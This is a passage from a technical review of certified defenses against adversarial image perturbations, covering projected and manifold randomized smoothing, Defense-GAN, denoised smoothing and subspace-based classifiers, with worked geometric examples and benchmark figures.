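‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R,

and Proposition 1 already covers every δ with ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

The radii on CIFAR-10 were close to those of standard smoothing, so the projection makes little difference against an attacker limited only by the ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

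Perturbing the discarded directions does not help the attacker. If δ changes the classifier's prediction, its projection UUᵀδ does too, because it has the same p coordinates in the subspace, and it is at most as long as δ. The shortest adversarial perturbation therefore lies entirely within the subspace, unless the limits on pixel values rule it out.

### Attacks that use some of the kept directions

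The nullspace attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images was one part of a larger test. After each attack step, Pfrommer and colleagues capped the length of the perturbation's high-variance part at a fixed value, here called the allowance. The low-variance part was limited only by the ℓ∞ limit. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier got right at three ℓ∞ limits.

| Allowance | Standard, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Standard, 32/255 | Projected, all three sizes |
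|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 71% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 28% | 20% | 35% |

For a fixed allowance, the projected classifier's accuracy does not change as the attack grows. An attack of size 8/255 can already have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, which is apparently enough to use up even the largest allowance. A higher ℓ∞ limit then adds only to the discarded part of the perturbation, which never reaches the network. Standard smoothing lacks this protection, and with an allowance of 1.0 its accuracy falls from 34% to 20% as the attack grows.

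A larger allowance hurts both classifiers badly. The projected one drops from 79% to 35%, and at 8/255 with an allowance of 1.0 it is only one point ahead of standard smoothing. The projection helps most when the attacker can make large changes in the discarded directions and only small ones in the kept directions. An ordinary attacker has no separate allowance and can put most of the perturbation into the kept directions.

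With 500 images, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the gaps of one to four points at 8/255 could be due to chance. The gaps of 15 to 20 points at 32/255 are too large for that. The absolute figures are also pessimistic because each image had only 100 noisy copies. At the customary 0.1% error setting, the leading class in a two-way race needs about 67% of the votes with 100 copies, but only 50.5% with 100,000. With 100 copies, an image with a true vote of 60 to 40 would usually lead to an abstention. Using more copies takes a lot of compute. *RRISE* puts the compute for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 copies each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

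The figures are optimistic in another respect, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images. The certificates give a rough lower bound. If about half of the correctly classified images have a radius above 0.5, as with standard smoothing, then the projected classifier is provably right on roughly 43% of images when the allowance is 0.5. The attack left 58% correct, so the true figure is probably between 43% and 58%. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a similar gap for smoothing in general, and proposes a certified radius that also accounts for how fast the base classifier's scores can change.

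### Attackers who know the projection

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it. For projected smoothing, the attacker would know the network, the noise level and U. This knowledge doesn't weaken the certificate, because the proof covers every perturbation in the certified region, however the attacker found it.

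Knowing U mainly helps an attacker avoid directions that the projection removes, and the gradient already excludes those directions. By the chain rule, the gradient of a score h(Uᵀx) with respect to the image x is U∇h(Uᵀx), a combination of the kept components. An ordinary gradient attack on the whole pipeline therefore moves within the subspace automatically.

Without a certificate, an attacker who knows about the defence can do much better than one who doesn't. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) reported that their projection onto principal components doubled the resources needed by an attacker who knew about it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence for MNIST and attacked 26 networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The most robust network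 kept 25, and fooling it took perturbations nearly three times as long as fooling the one that kept all 784.

But these networks were fully connected, and almost any undefended convolutional network, the usual kind for images, was more robust. Carlini and Wagner then turned the kept components back into an image and gave it to a convolutional network, as projected smoothing does, but without the noise. This network was no more robust than one without the projection, so on MNIST the kept directions were all an attacker needed. The test measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example in any direction, so it does not show that removing the other directions is pointless.

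### A projection defence that failed

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) presents a defence against attackers who can change only a few pixels, but can change each by any amount. The defence uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Most of a small image's content lies in a few of these patterns, so the defence keeps only the k largest coefficients (40 out of 784 for MNIST) and passes the result to a network trained on images compressed the same way.

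Compression alone would not be enough, because one extremely bright pixel can affect all the coefficients. The defence therefore alternates between estimating which pixels the attacker changed and recomputing the coefficients without those changes. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, an attack reduced accuracy from 87.8% to zero and the correction restored it to 85.7%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.0% to zero and recovered to 72.8%. Both attacks, however, targeted the network without the correction step.

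Bafna and colleagues also proved a theorem, but it bounds only the distance between the recovered coefficients and the k largest coefficients of the original image. The network's output could still change within that distance. They acknowledged that an attacker who knew the algorithm might exploit this, but thought it unclear how, since they believed the defence was not differentiable and so gave an attacker no gradient to follow.

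The correction turned out to be differentiable. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treated the correction and the network as a single function and ran an existing attack on it. The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The original results had already looked too good, because they included over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, when 25 are enough to make people read a digit differently.

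A bound on the recovery error certifies a prediction only if the classifier's answer is also proven constant within that error. Smoothing the network could in principle have provided that proof, but the recovery theorem holds only under narrow conditions. With k = 40 and 784 pixels, the inequality in its proof allows less than one changed pixel. In projected smoothing, the fixed linear map removes nullspace perturbations exactly, and the vote covers small changes to what remains. Pfrommer and colleagues cite the failure of the earlier defence as a direct motivation for their certified version.

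### Attackers limited pixel by pixel

Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can use the discarded directions to make a perturbation smaller, even though the classifier ignores them. In the earlier example in the plane, with U = (0.6, 0.8) and R = 0.3, moving straight along U to the edge of the certified region requires the perturbation (0.18, 0.24), whose ℓ∞ norm is 0.24. Adding (0.034, −0.026), which lies in the nullspace, gives about (0.214, 0.214). This still changes the coordinate along U by 0.3, but its ℓ∞ norm is only about 0.214.

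The constant by which Awasthi and colleagues divide the ℓ2 radius takes this into account. It is the projection's ∞→2 norm, the greatest length that can remain after projecting a perturbation whose entries are all between −1 and 1:

κ = max ‖Uᵀz‖₂ over all z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ 1.

A perturbation with ℓ∞ norm ε changes the p coordinates by at most κε, so the certificate covers it if ε ≤ R/κ. In the example, κ = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and R/κ = 0.214. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues point out in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) that some perturbation of norm ε always changes the coordinates by the full κε, so no ℓ∞ ball with radius above R/κ fits inside the certified region.

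κ lies between √p and √d. It cannot exceed √d, because z has length at most √d and projection does not lengthen it. For the lower limit, if each entry of z is chosen to be 1 or −1 at random, the squared length of Uᵀz is p on average, so at least one choice gives a length of √p or more. In the plane, the limits are 1 and 1.41, so U = (0.6, 0.8) is almost the worst case. With U = (1, 0), κ would be 1 and the ℓ∞ radius would be the full 0.3.

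Computing κ exactly is NP-hard, but an upper bound is enough for a valid certificate, and Awasthi and colleagues developed a fast algorithm to find one. They also searched for subspaces that reconstruct the images well and have a small κ. For CIFAR-10, with 200 dimensions in each colour channel, κ must lie between √600 ≈ 24.5 and √3072 ≈ 55.4, and their upper bound was 30.22. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, this bound raises the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius to 0.0165, from 0.0090 when κ is taken to be √3072.

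These radii apply to changes in the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, not in pixels. Brightening a whole channel evenly alters 1,024 pixel values but only one coefficient, which helps explain why κ can be much smaller in this representation. Awasthi and colleagues argue that the coefficients matter in their own right, because a large change to a single one is visible even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09. The improvement does not carry over to an attacker whose limit is on changes to pixel values.

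### Stronger noise in fewer directions

Projection can also increase R itself, because noise of the same total length can be up to √(d/p) times as strong in each direction when it is confined to the subspace.

For d = 3,072 and p = 450, the factor is 2.61. Ordinary noise with σ = 0.25 and subspace noise with σ = 0.65 both have a length of about 13.9. If the leading class keeps 99% of the vote under the stronger noise, the radius grows from 0.58 to 1.52. If its share drops to 81%, the radius is back at 0.58, and below that share the radius is smaller than with ordinary noise. Some drop is likely, because ordinary noise has about 85% of its energy in the directions that the projection discards, while the stronger noise puts the same total energy into the directions that carry the image. This may be why half the maximum factor worked best for Awasthi and colleagues.

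At radius 1.0, Awasthi and colleagues achieved about 65% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 50% for a smoothed classifier with adversarial training. They trained each method for only four perturbation sizes, so part of the gain may come from the coarse choice of settings.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the work, considered the loss of certified accuracy at very small radii a poor trade. An attacker who knows that the classifier is weaker at small radii can make small changes. The reviewer added that the method's advantage comes at certified accuracies of 10% to 30%, which are close to what a constant classifier achieves. The reply was that nobody knows the size of an attack in advance, so a slight loss at small radii can be worth a large gain at larger ones. The reviewer accepted this point but declined to champion the paper.

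Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, raise the vote share instead. They partition the pixels so that images stay more recognisable under noise, which makes the network more confident and increases the certified radius.

The same NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the loss at small radii came from using a linear projection fixed before training, and suggested smoothing in a low-dimensional representation that the network learns. The reviewer conceded that most of the existing theory would then no longer apply.

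## When the data do not lie near one flat subspace

A flat subspace large enough to hold most photographs also holds many images that look nothing like photographs. Projecting onto a curved manifold, or onto one in several pieces, could remove more of the perturbations an attacker can use. Pfrommer and colleagues left this to future research, provided the guarantee still applies in the original input space.

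### Projection onto a circle

Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin of the plane. The map π(x) = x/‖x‖₂ sends each point to the nearest point of the circle, so the classifier receives only an angle. If it takes a vote over copies of the angle with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 radians, and the leading class gets 88.5% of the vote, the certified radius is 0.3 radians, or about 17° in either direction.

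The preimage argument applies unchanged. Every point whose angle is within 0.3 radians of x's angle gets the same answer as x, and these points form a cone with its tip at the centre of the circle. From x = (1, 0), a move straight outward is safe at any length, while a move straight inward is safe until it reaches the centre, where the projection is undefined. Just past the centre, the projection jumps to the opposite side of the circle.

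The closer a point is to the centre, the smaller the sideways move that takes it out of the cone. A point in the middle of the cone at distance r from the centre is r·sin(0.3), or about 0.296r, from the edge. That is 2.96 at r = 10, 0.296 on the circle, and only 0.03 at r = 0.1. A linear projection never lengthens a perturbation, but projecting onto the circle magnifies a small sideways step tenfold at r = 0.1.

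The safe directions also change from point to point. Adding (5, 0) to the point (1, 0) leaves its angle unchanged, but adding it to (0, 1) gives (5, 1) and turns the angle by 1.37 radians, far outside the certified range. With a linear projection, a perturbation in the nullspace is safe at every input, so a single matrix describes the directions in which perturbations can be arbitrarily large. No single matrix does this for an irregularly curved manifold, though one can still check a particular input by projecting it onto the manifold and finding where the projection lies.

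A manifold in several pieces limits the safe distance too. Suppose each class lies on one of two parallel lines one unit apart, and we project every input to the nearest point on either line. Moving down from the lower line is safe at any distance, but moving up is safe only up to 0.5, because beyond that the upper line is closer. The reach of a set is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the set. It is 1 for the circle and 0.5 for the two lines, but nobody knows it for the manifold of photographs. A step at right angles to a smooth manifold always projects back to its starting point if it is shorter than the reach, but a longer step may not.

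### Encoders with a known Lipschitz constant

Zeng and colleagues avoid describing the preimage by bounding how much the encoder can stretch distances. They build the encoder from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of every perturbation, and an activation function that sorts small groups of numbers. The encoder therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a radius certified for its output also holds in the input space.

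The certificate covers only a ball, so it is limited in every direction. The encoder also does not reduce the dimension. Zeng and colleagues count 32,768 numbers in the hidden layer for CIFAR-10, more than ten times as many as in the image.

The encoder maps some different inputs to the same output, because sorting turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into (1, 2). The preimage of the certified ball may therefore be larger than the ball in the input space, but the Lipschitz argument does not account for this.

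Making layers orthogonal also reduces the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and half the layers orthogonal, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.472 to 0.444. When Zeng and colleagues made 13 of the 18 layers orthogonal, it fell to 0.387. On ImageNet, the time per image fell from about 100 seconds to 48, but the average radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, take the same approach without noise. They start from a version of CLIP that others had trained to resist attacks, and train it further so that the embeddings of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. They then fit a mean and a covariance matrix to each class. They assign a new image to the class whose cloud best fits its embedding, after allowing for the size of the cloud and how common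 the class is.

A formula gives the distance an embedding can move before the answer might change. For two equally common classes whose embeddings form round clouds with the same spread, this is the exact distance to the plane halfway between the two means. If the means are 4 apart and the embedding sits at one of them, the distance is 2. Dividing by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image converts this distance into a radius in the input space, so a constant of 10 would give a radius of 0.2. In this example, the answer is the same everywhere on one side of the plane, but the converted radius covers only a ball around the image.

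On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies are 78.2% at radius 0.5 and 40.5% at radius 1, while the best competing figures in the comparison are 60.2% and 39.5%. However, Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image. The sample can miss the steepest point, which makes the constant too small and the radius too large. The figures are therefore valid certificates only if the estimates are true upper bounds, which sampling cannot guarantee.

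Another theorem covers embeddings that only approximately follow the fitted Gaussians. If the distribution of the embeddings differs from the fitted one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a loss of up to ten percentage points.

### Projection with a generative model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, contains a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. *Defense-GAN* (2018) uses the set of images that G can produce as the manifold. To classify an image x, the defence uses gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x. It then classifies G(z) instead of x. The idea was that natural images lie close to this manifold and adversarial images lie further away, so the projection should reduce the perturbation.

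In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence on MNIST. They first searched for a z whose generated image was close to x but misclassified. The search always succeeded, with perturbations only about 1.46 times as long as those that fooled an undefended network. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, since they already lie on the manifold.

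The real defence stopped them only because its projection was imperfect and moved them to other images. Athalye and colleagues therefore tried another attack, which reduced accuracy to 55% by running the actual projection but treating it as if it did nothing when computing gradients. A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) reduced accuracy to 3% by searching for pairs of lists z and z′ that produce similar images with different classifications. The paper also used such pairs for adversarial training and reported the most robust MNIST classifier known at the time, though again without a certificate.

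A certificate for this kind of defence would have to prove that the classifier's prediction is constant around G(z), which smoothing could do. It would also have to bound how far the projection can move when the input moves.

The triangle inequality gives such a limit for an exact nearest-point projection, even onto a curved manifold. Let η be the distance from x to the manifold:

1. The perturbed input x + δ is at most η + ‖δ‖₂ away from π(x), because x is η away.
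2. The nearest manifold point to x + δ, which is π(x + δ), is no further from it than π(x) is.
3. The points π(x) and π(x + δ) are therefore at most 2(η + ‖δ‖₂) apart.

If the answer is the same at every manifold point within a distance R of π(x), every perturbation of length up to R/2 − η is safe. On the circle, η is zero and an angle of 0.3 radians corresponds to a straight-line distance of 0.299. The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.149, about half the true value of 0.296, and the bound does not identify any of the directions in which a perturbation of any length is safe.

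Defense-GAN does not meet the condition, because gradient descent through a deep network may not find the nearest point. It can end at different points for almost identical inputs, or for the same input with different random starts. For varied photographs, η would probably also exceed R/2, which would leave no certified ball.

Another approach is to train a network to perform the projection in a single pass. Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, does this to find defects in images of industrial products. The training procedure pastes unrelated textures into pictures of flawless products, and the network learns to restore the originals. The difference between an image and its restored version then reveals any defect. (Projected smoothing throws this difference away.)

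Bauer requires the network to leave an image unchanged exactly when it is normal. Ordinary autoencoders often fail to do this, because they learn only to reproduce normal images and may reproduce abnormal ones just as well. In Bauer's account, a good learned projection sends large regions of the input space to similar points of the manifold. This is close to what a certificate by projection needs, but the points are only similar, and nothing limits how much they differ for inputs unlike the corrupted images used in training. The output of Bauer's ideal projection, which changes as few pixels as possible, can also change abruptly when a different set of pixels becomes the smallest one to correct.

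### Diffusion models inside randomized smoothing

Some valid certificates do use diffusion models, but they apply the model after adding noise. Denoised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with a denoiser, and classifies the result. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the usual certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. The classifier itself does not need to be trained on noisy images.

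In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without retraining either. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points better than any earlier method and 30 points better than earlier denoised smoothing. A diffusion model can remove noise of many different strengths, so it can be set to match σ. It can remove the noise gradually in many steps or, with much less computation, in one.

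A denoiser resembles a projection onto a curved manifold, since it turns a noisy picture into something like a natural one. But it improves the certificate only by increasing the leading class's share of the vote. With σ = 0.5, an increase from 80% to 99% raises the radius from 0.42 to 1.16. The certified region is still a ball, because the noise enters in every direction of the input space and one cannot tell from the vote share which directions the denoiser removes. If the denoiser came before the noise, it would serve as π in the preimage argument, but the certificate would then require a proven bound on how far a perturbation of the input can move the denoiser's output.

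Later work still certifies an ℓ2 ball around the input. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and uses the input to guide the diffusion model at each step as it forms an image. It treats every step as a differentially private mechanism, meaning that a small change in the input can alter the distribution of the step's output only by a limited amount. Adding up these limits gives a certificate for the entire process. On ImageNet, one way of guiding the model improved both ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy against ℓ2-bounded perturbations. Sun and colleagues also use diffusion denoising to certify an ℓ2 ball, and they vary the noise level between inputs.

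Certifying images with diffusion models is slow. In the ImageNet comparison by Emmanouilidis and colleagues, a diffusion method called DensePure certified 67.0% of images at radius 1 and took 36 minutes per image. The method of Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% in 26 minutes. Emmanouilidis and colleagues' own method took under three minutes and certified 45.7%, though that percentage is subject to the doubt about the method's Lipschitz estimates.

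Projected smoothing could also use a denoiser and still certify perturbations of any size in the directions the projection removes, because the proof for linear projections holds whatever is computed after the projection. A system could reconstruct the image from its p coordinates, add noise in all d dimensions, and pass the result to a diffusion model and then a classifier. The denoiser might increase the certified radius in the remaining directions. This combination appears to be untested.

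### A union of flat subspaces

An unbounded region is possible without a single subspace, and even without noise. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) assume that each class lies near its own low-dimensional subspace through the origin. The union of these subspaces is not flat, because adding a point from one to a point from another usually gives a point in neither.

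Pal and colleagues first prove that robustness requires the data to be concentrated. Suppose all inputs are scaled to lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier is correct throughout an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around all but a share δ of them. Then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a set of volume at most C·e^(−dε), where d is the input dimension and C is the volume of the region in which the classifier predicts that class. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 10^−133. Concentration alone isn't enough, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place, but a robust classifier exists if the sets for different classes are also far enough apart. Pal and colleagues could construct one for a union of subspaces.

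Their classifier tries to write an input x as a combination of a few training images s₁, s₂, … plus an error e. It chooses the coefficients cᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ |cᵢ| + (λ/2)‖e‖₂², where x = Σᵢ cᵢsᵢ + e.

The sum of absolute values favours combinations of few images, and λ sets the penalty for the error. If x lies near the subspace of its own class, most of the selected images should belong to that class.

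The certificate comes from the dual of this problem, a second optimization problem with an equivalent solution. Its solution is the point w closest to λx that satisfies |sᵢᵀw| ≤ 1 for every training image sᵢ. These inequalities define a polyhedron whose faces correspond to training images. If sᵢᵀw is 1 or −1, w lies on the face of sᵢ, and that image is called active. The classifier uses only the labels of the active images and returns, for example, the most common one.

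Take two training points in the plane, (1, 0) with label A and (0, 1) with label B. The polyhedron is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). Let λ = 2 and x = (1, 0.2). Then λx = (2, 0.4), and the nearest point of the square is w = (1, 0.4), on its right side. Only the training point (1, 0) is active at w, so the predicted label is A.

An input x′ gets the same answer if the nearest point of the square to 2x′ is also on the right-hand side, away from the corners. This holds when the first coordinate of x′ is at least 0.5 and the second is between −0.5 and 0.5. The certified region is therefore a strip that starts at 0.5 and extends to the right indefinitely.

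In general, the region is the sum of a face and a cone, divided by λ. The face is the part of the polyhedron where the same training images are active. The cone contains every combination of those images with non-negative coefficients, with an image's sign reversed if sᵢᵀw is −1. Adding such a combination to a point w on the face moves it straight out from the polyhedron, so the nearest point of the polyhedron is still w and the same images remain active. The coefficients can be arbitrarily large, so the region is unbounded.

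These unlimited directions differ from those of projected smoothing, whose linear projection allows unlimited moves at right angles to its subspace. The cone consists of combinations of training images, so it points along the data. In the example, an input can move any distance to the right, along class A's line, but a sideways move must end less than 0.5 from that line.

The dual classifier can also have unlimited directions of that kind. Suppose every input had a third coordinate that was zero in all the training data. Changing that coordinate would not change any product sᵢᵀw, so the same images would stay active. In general, a perturbation at right angles to every training image can't change the classifier's answer.

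In *Certified Defenses Against Near-Subspace Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks*, Pal and Vidal also treat the simpler case in which both the data and the attacks lie exactly on the subspaces. The optimization then allows no error e, and the certified region is just the cone.

On MNIST, Pal and colleagues scaled every image to length 1 and compared their dual classifier with an ordinary network after randomized smoothing. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.06. They then attacked this network with perturbations confined to the region covered by their own certificate. Its accuracy fell below 10% at a perturbation size of about 0.4, while the dual classifier kept its original answers throughout.

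The experiment confirms that the new polyhedral certificate covers perturbations that defeat a smoothed network. It does not compare the two classifiers fairly, because the attack could use only perturbations already proven harmless to the polyhedral one. Neither certified region generally contains the other, since smoothing also covers some perturbations that the polyhedral certificate does not. Pal and colleagues looked for perturbations of this second kind with a separate attack.

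They also smoothed the dual classifier to give it an ordinary ℓ2 certificate. Smoothing produces a different classifier, and the original unbounded guarantee does not automatically apply to it because noisy copies of an input can fall outside the polyhedral region.

The main limitation is that the classifier is likely to be accurate only if the classes lie near separate flat subspaces. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure, and hope to extend the method to general image manifolds. The certificate still holds for any set of training points, since it depends only on the geometry of the polyhedron.

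### An ellipsoid along the data

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing*, the method of Niazi and colleagues, follows a curved manifold by shaping the noise to the data around each input x. Let λⱼ be the variance of the 500 nearest data points along their j-th principal direction. The method adds noise of standard deviation σ√λⱼ in that direction. Dividing each coordinate by √λⱼ makes the noise equally strong in all the retained directions, so the usual formula gives a radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the lower bound on the vote share. In the original coordinates, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λⱼ from x along direction j.

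Niazi and colleagues used only 100 noisy copies per image to estimate the vote, which limits r to about 1.5σ. So at σ = 1, the certificate extends at most about 1.5 standard deviations of the neighbours' variation in each direction.

The certified region has no thickness in directions that the neighbours do not span. Each face photograph in the main experiment has 150,528 numbers, and 500 neighbours span at most 499 directions once their mean is subtracted, so changing a single pixel by one brightness step would almost certainly take the image out of the region. Projected smoothing has nearly the opposite strengths, since it allows any change in the directions it discards but only a small one in those it keeps.

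The experiment used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, and a network that classifies whether the person is smiling. On 100 test images, certified accuracy at σ = 0.02 was 93% with ordinary smoothing and 92% with manifold smoothing. At σ = 1, it was 45% with ordinary smoothing and 86% with manifold smoothing.

But at the same σ, the two kinds of noise differ in length. At σ = 1, ordinary noise has a typical length of 388, and the manifold noise has a length of about 60. Niazi and colleagues therefore ran two more tests with noise of the same length as the manifold noise. They spread it equally over all directions of the input space in one test and equally over the local subspace in the other. The table gives the certified accuracies.

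| σ | Length of ordinary noise | Length of manifold noise | Ordinary smoothing | Equal length, all directions | Equal length, local subspace | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 6 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 30 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 388 | 60 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 776 | 121 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At σ = 0.1, the difference in noise length explains the entire gap. At σ = 0.5, it explains 35 of the 46 percentage points. Confining the noise to the local subspace matters most at σ = 1, where it raises certified accuracy from 47% to 82%. Matching the noise to the variance in each direction adds only four more points (four images), which could be due to chance.

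Even 45% overstates what ordinary smoothing achieved. Under heavy noise the network predicted "no smile" for almost any picture, so most of its correct certificates were for people who were not smiling. The network was also not trained on noisy images, although networks for randomized smoothing usually are. This puts ordinary smoothing at a disadvantage, because its noise looks much less like natural variation than the other method's noise does. The percentages count images with any certificate, although ordinary smoothing certifies a ball in the input space and the other method certifies a flat ellipsoid.

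Curvature affects how well the ellipsoid follows the manifold. Using more neighbours gives a more precise estimate of the local directions, but the added neighbours are further away, where the manifold has begun to bend. Niazi and colleagues prove an error bound that reflects both effects. For k neighbours within a distance ρ, on an m-dimensional manifold with reach τ, the relative error is roughly of order √(m/k) + ρ/τ. In the experiments with heavy noise, between 250 and 750 neighbours generally gave more stable results than 128 or 1,000.

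Niazi and colleagues also applied the method inside a network, by adding noise to concept activations that another system computes from an ImageNet photograph. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.8% with manifold smoothing and 0% with ordinary smoothing. This certificate covers changes to the activations and, by the preimage argument, every photograph whose activations fall inside the ellipsoid. But the ellipsoid is flat in this space too, so even a tiny change to the photograph is likely to move its activations outside it.

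## When ignoring a direction is a mistake

Projected smoothing gives the same prediction however far an input moves in the discarded directions. This is an advantage only if no such move should change the prediction. Pfrommer and colleagues defend the method with weaker claims. They describe the discarded components as features that "contribute nothing to classification accuracy" and expect a robust classifier to ignore small changes in them, but their certificate covers changes of any size.

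The full argument for an unbounded certificate needs three premises:

1. The discarded directions vary little in the data.
2. Directions that vary little carry no information about the class.
3. Both of these hold for every input the classifier will meet.

The discarded directions are chosen because the training images vary little along them on average, but a few images can still have a lot of energy there. Even if these directions hold just 1% of the variance, one image in 200 could have as much energy in them as a typical image has in total, and those images would account for only half of the 1%. Photographs of gravel or striped fabric might be examples.

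The small loss of accuracy on test images shows only that the network can do without the discarded components when it has the kept ones, which is not enough to confirm the second premise. In a natural photograph of a cat, the coarse shapes and the fine detail both belong to the cat, so either might be enough to identify it. Clean accuracy does not show how much information about the class the discarded components carry on their own, or what the classifier should answer when the kept and discarded components indicate different classes.

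### Class information in low-variance components

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested the components separately on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained one network on images projected onto the leading components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and another on images projected onto the lowest-variance components, which held 20% (the two sets overlap). The first network classified 45% of test images correctly and the second 55%. Networks trained on the low-variance components also did better on the other datasets, except those whose images had no background.

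This contradicts the second premise as it stands, but the low-variance subspace in the experiment is much larger than the one that projected smoothing discards, which usually holds 1% to 5% of the variance. On CIFAR-10, 98 components hold 90% of the variance, so the last 20% would be spread over more than 2,900 components, including most of the 450 that Pfrommer and colleagues keep. Much of the class information may lie in this overlap, which the projection preserves. A direct test would be to train a network on only the part of each image that the projection discards and measure how far its accuracy exceeds chance. Pfrommer and colleagues do not report such a test.

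Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how well a linear classifier can fit the labels using only the leading components. For images without backgrounds, a fifth of the dimensions gave a good fit. The fit was worse for CIFAR-100, which has similar images to CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and on TinyImageNet it improved only in proportion to the number of components. Pfrommer and colleagues expect the biggest gains in certified volume on ImageNet, but ImageNet has backgrounds, high resolution and many classes, the three conditions under which the leading components did worst.

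### An image joined from two others

An attacker can make the two parts of an image disagree. Take the kept part of a truck photograph a and add the discarded part of a cat photograph b, amplified by a factor s:

z = UUᵀa + s(b − UUᵀb).

The discarded part of b has no component in the subspace, so Uᵀz = Uᵀa. If the classifier labels a as "truck", it gives z the same label and certified radius for every value of s.

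Suppose the projection replaces the first two pixels of a four-pixel image with their average, and does the same to the last two. Let a = (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which is bright on the left, and b = (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which has faint stripes. The projection keeps (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) of b and discards (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). With s = 2, adding twice this discarded part to a gives the joined image (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0). Its two averages are still 0.8 and 0.2, but its stripes are twice as strong as those of b. Any larger s would push a pixel out of the valid range.

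Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of 14 from the mean image and the projection discards 2% of the squared distance. The discarded part then has an ℓ2 norm of about 2, or typically nine brightness steps per pixel value. At s = 1, the cat would be a faint texture on the truck. At s = 5, the texture would be about 45 steps, and the cat's outline might be easier to see than the truck.

Black and white areas of a photograph leave little room for adding a second picture, so low-contrast photographs leave the most. They also tend to have a low offset t, and so a high bound on certified volume. Part of a large certified volume may therefore consist of images that look like something other than the original photograph.

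People do see two pictures in similar combinations. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, add the low spatial frequencies of one image, its coarse shapes, to the high frequencies of another, its fine detail. In their notation,

H = I₁·G₁ + I₂·(1 − G₂),

where the filters G₁ and G₂ let low frequencies through. One of their images looks like a tiger up close and a cheetah from a few metres away. They also describe earlier experiments in which people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture. People who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. Neither group noticed that there were two.

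The leading principal components of photographs are mostly coarse patterns, so a joined image is roughly a hybrid. A projected classifier would probably label the tiger and cheetah picture "cheetah", based on its coarse part, and certify that label even though a person up close would see a tiger. Whether this is an error depends on the viewing distance, since people further away see a cheetah too.

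Which picture a model names in a hybrid image also depends on the cutoff between coarse and fine. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested vision-language models on hybrid images. With the cutoff at 5% of the maximum frequency along each axis, every model named the fine picture in at least 98.7% of valid answers. At 15% the models were close to evenly split, and at 30% they named the coarse picture in 92.7% to 96.4% of answers.

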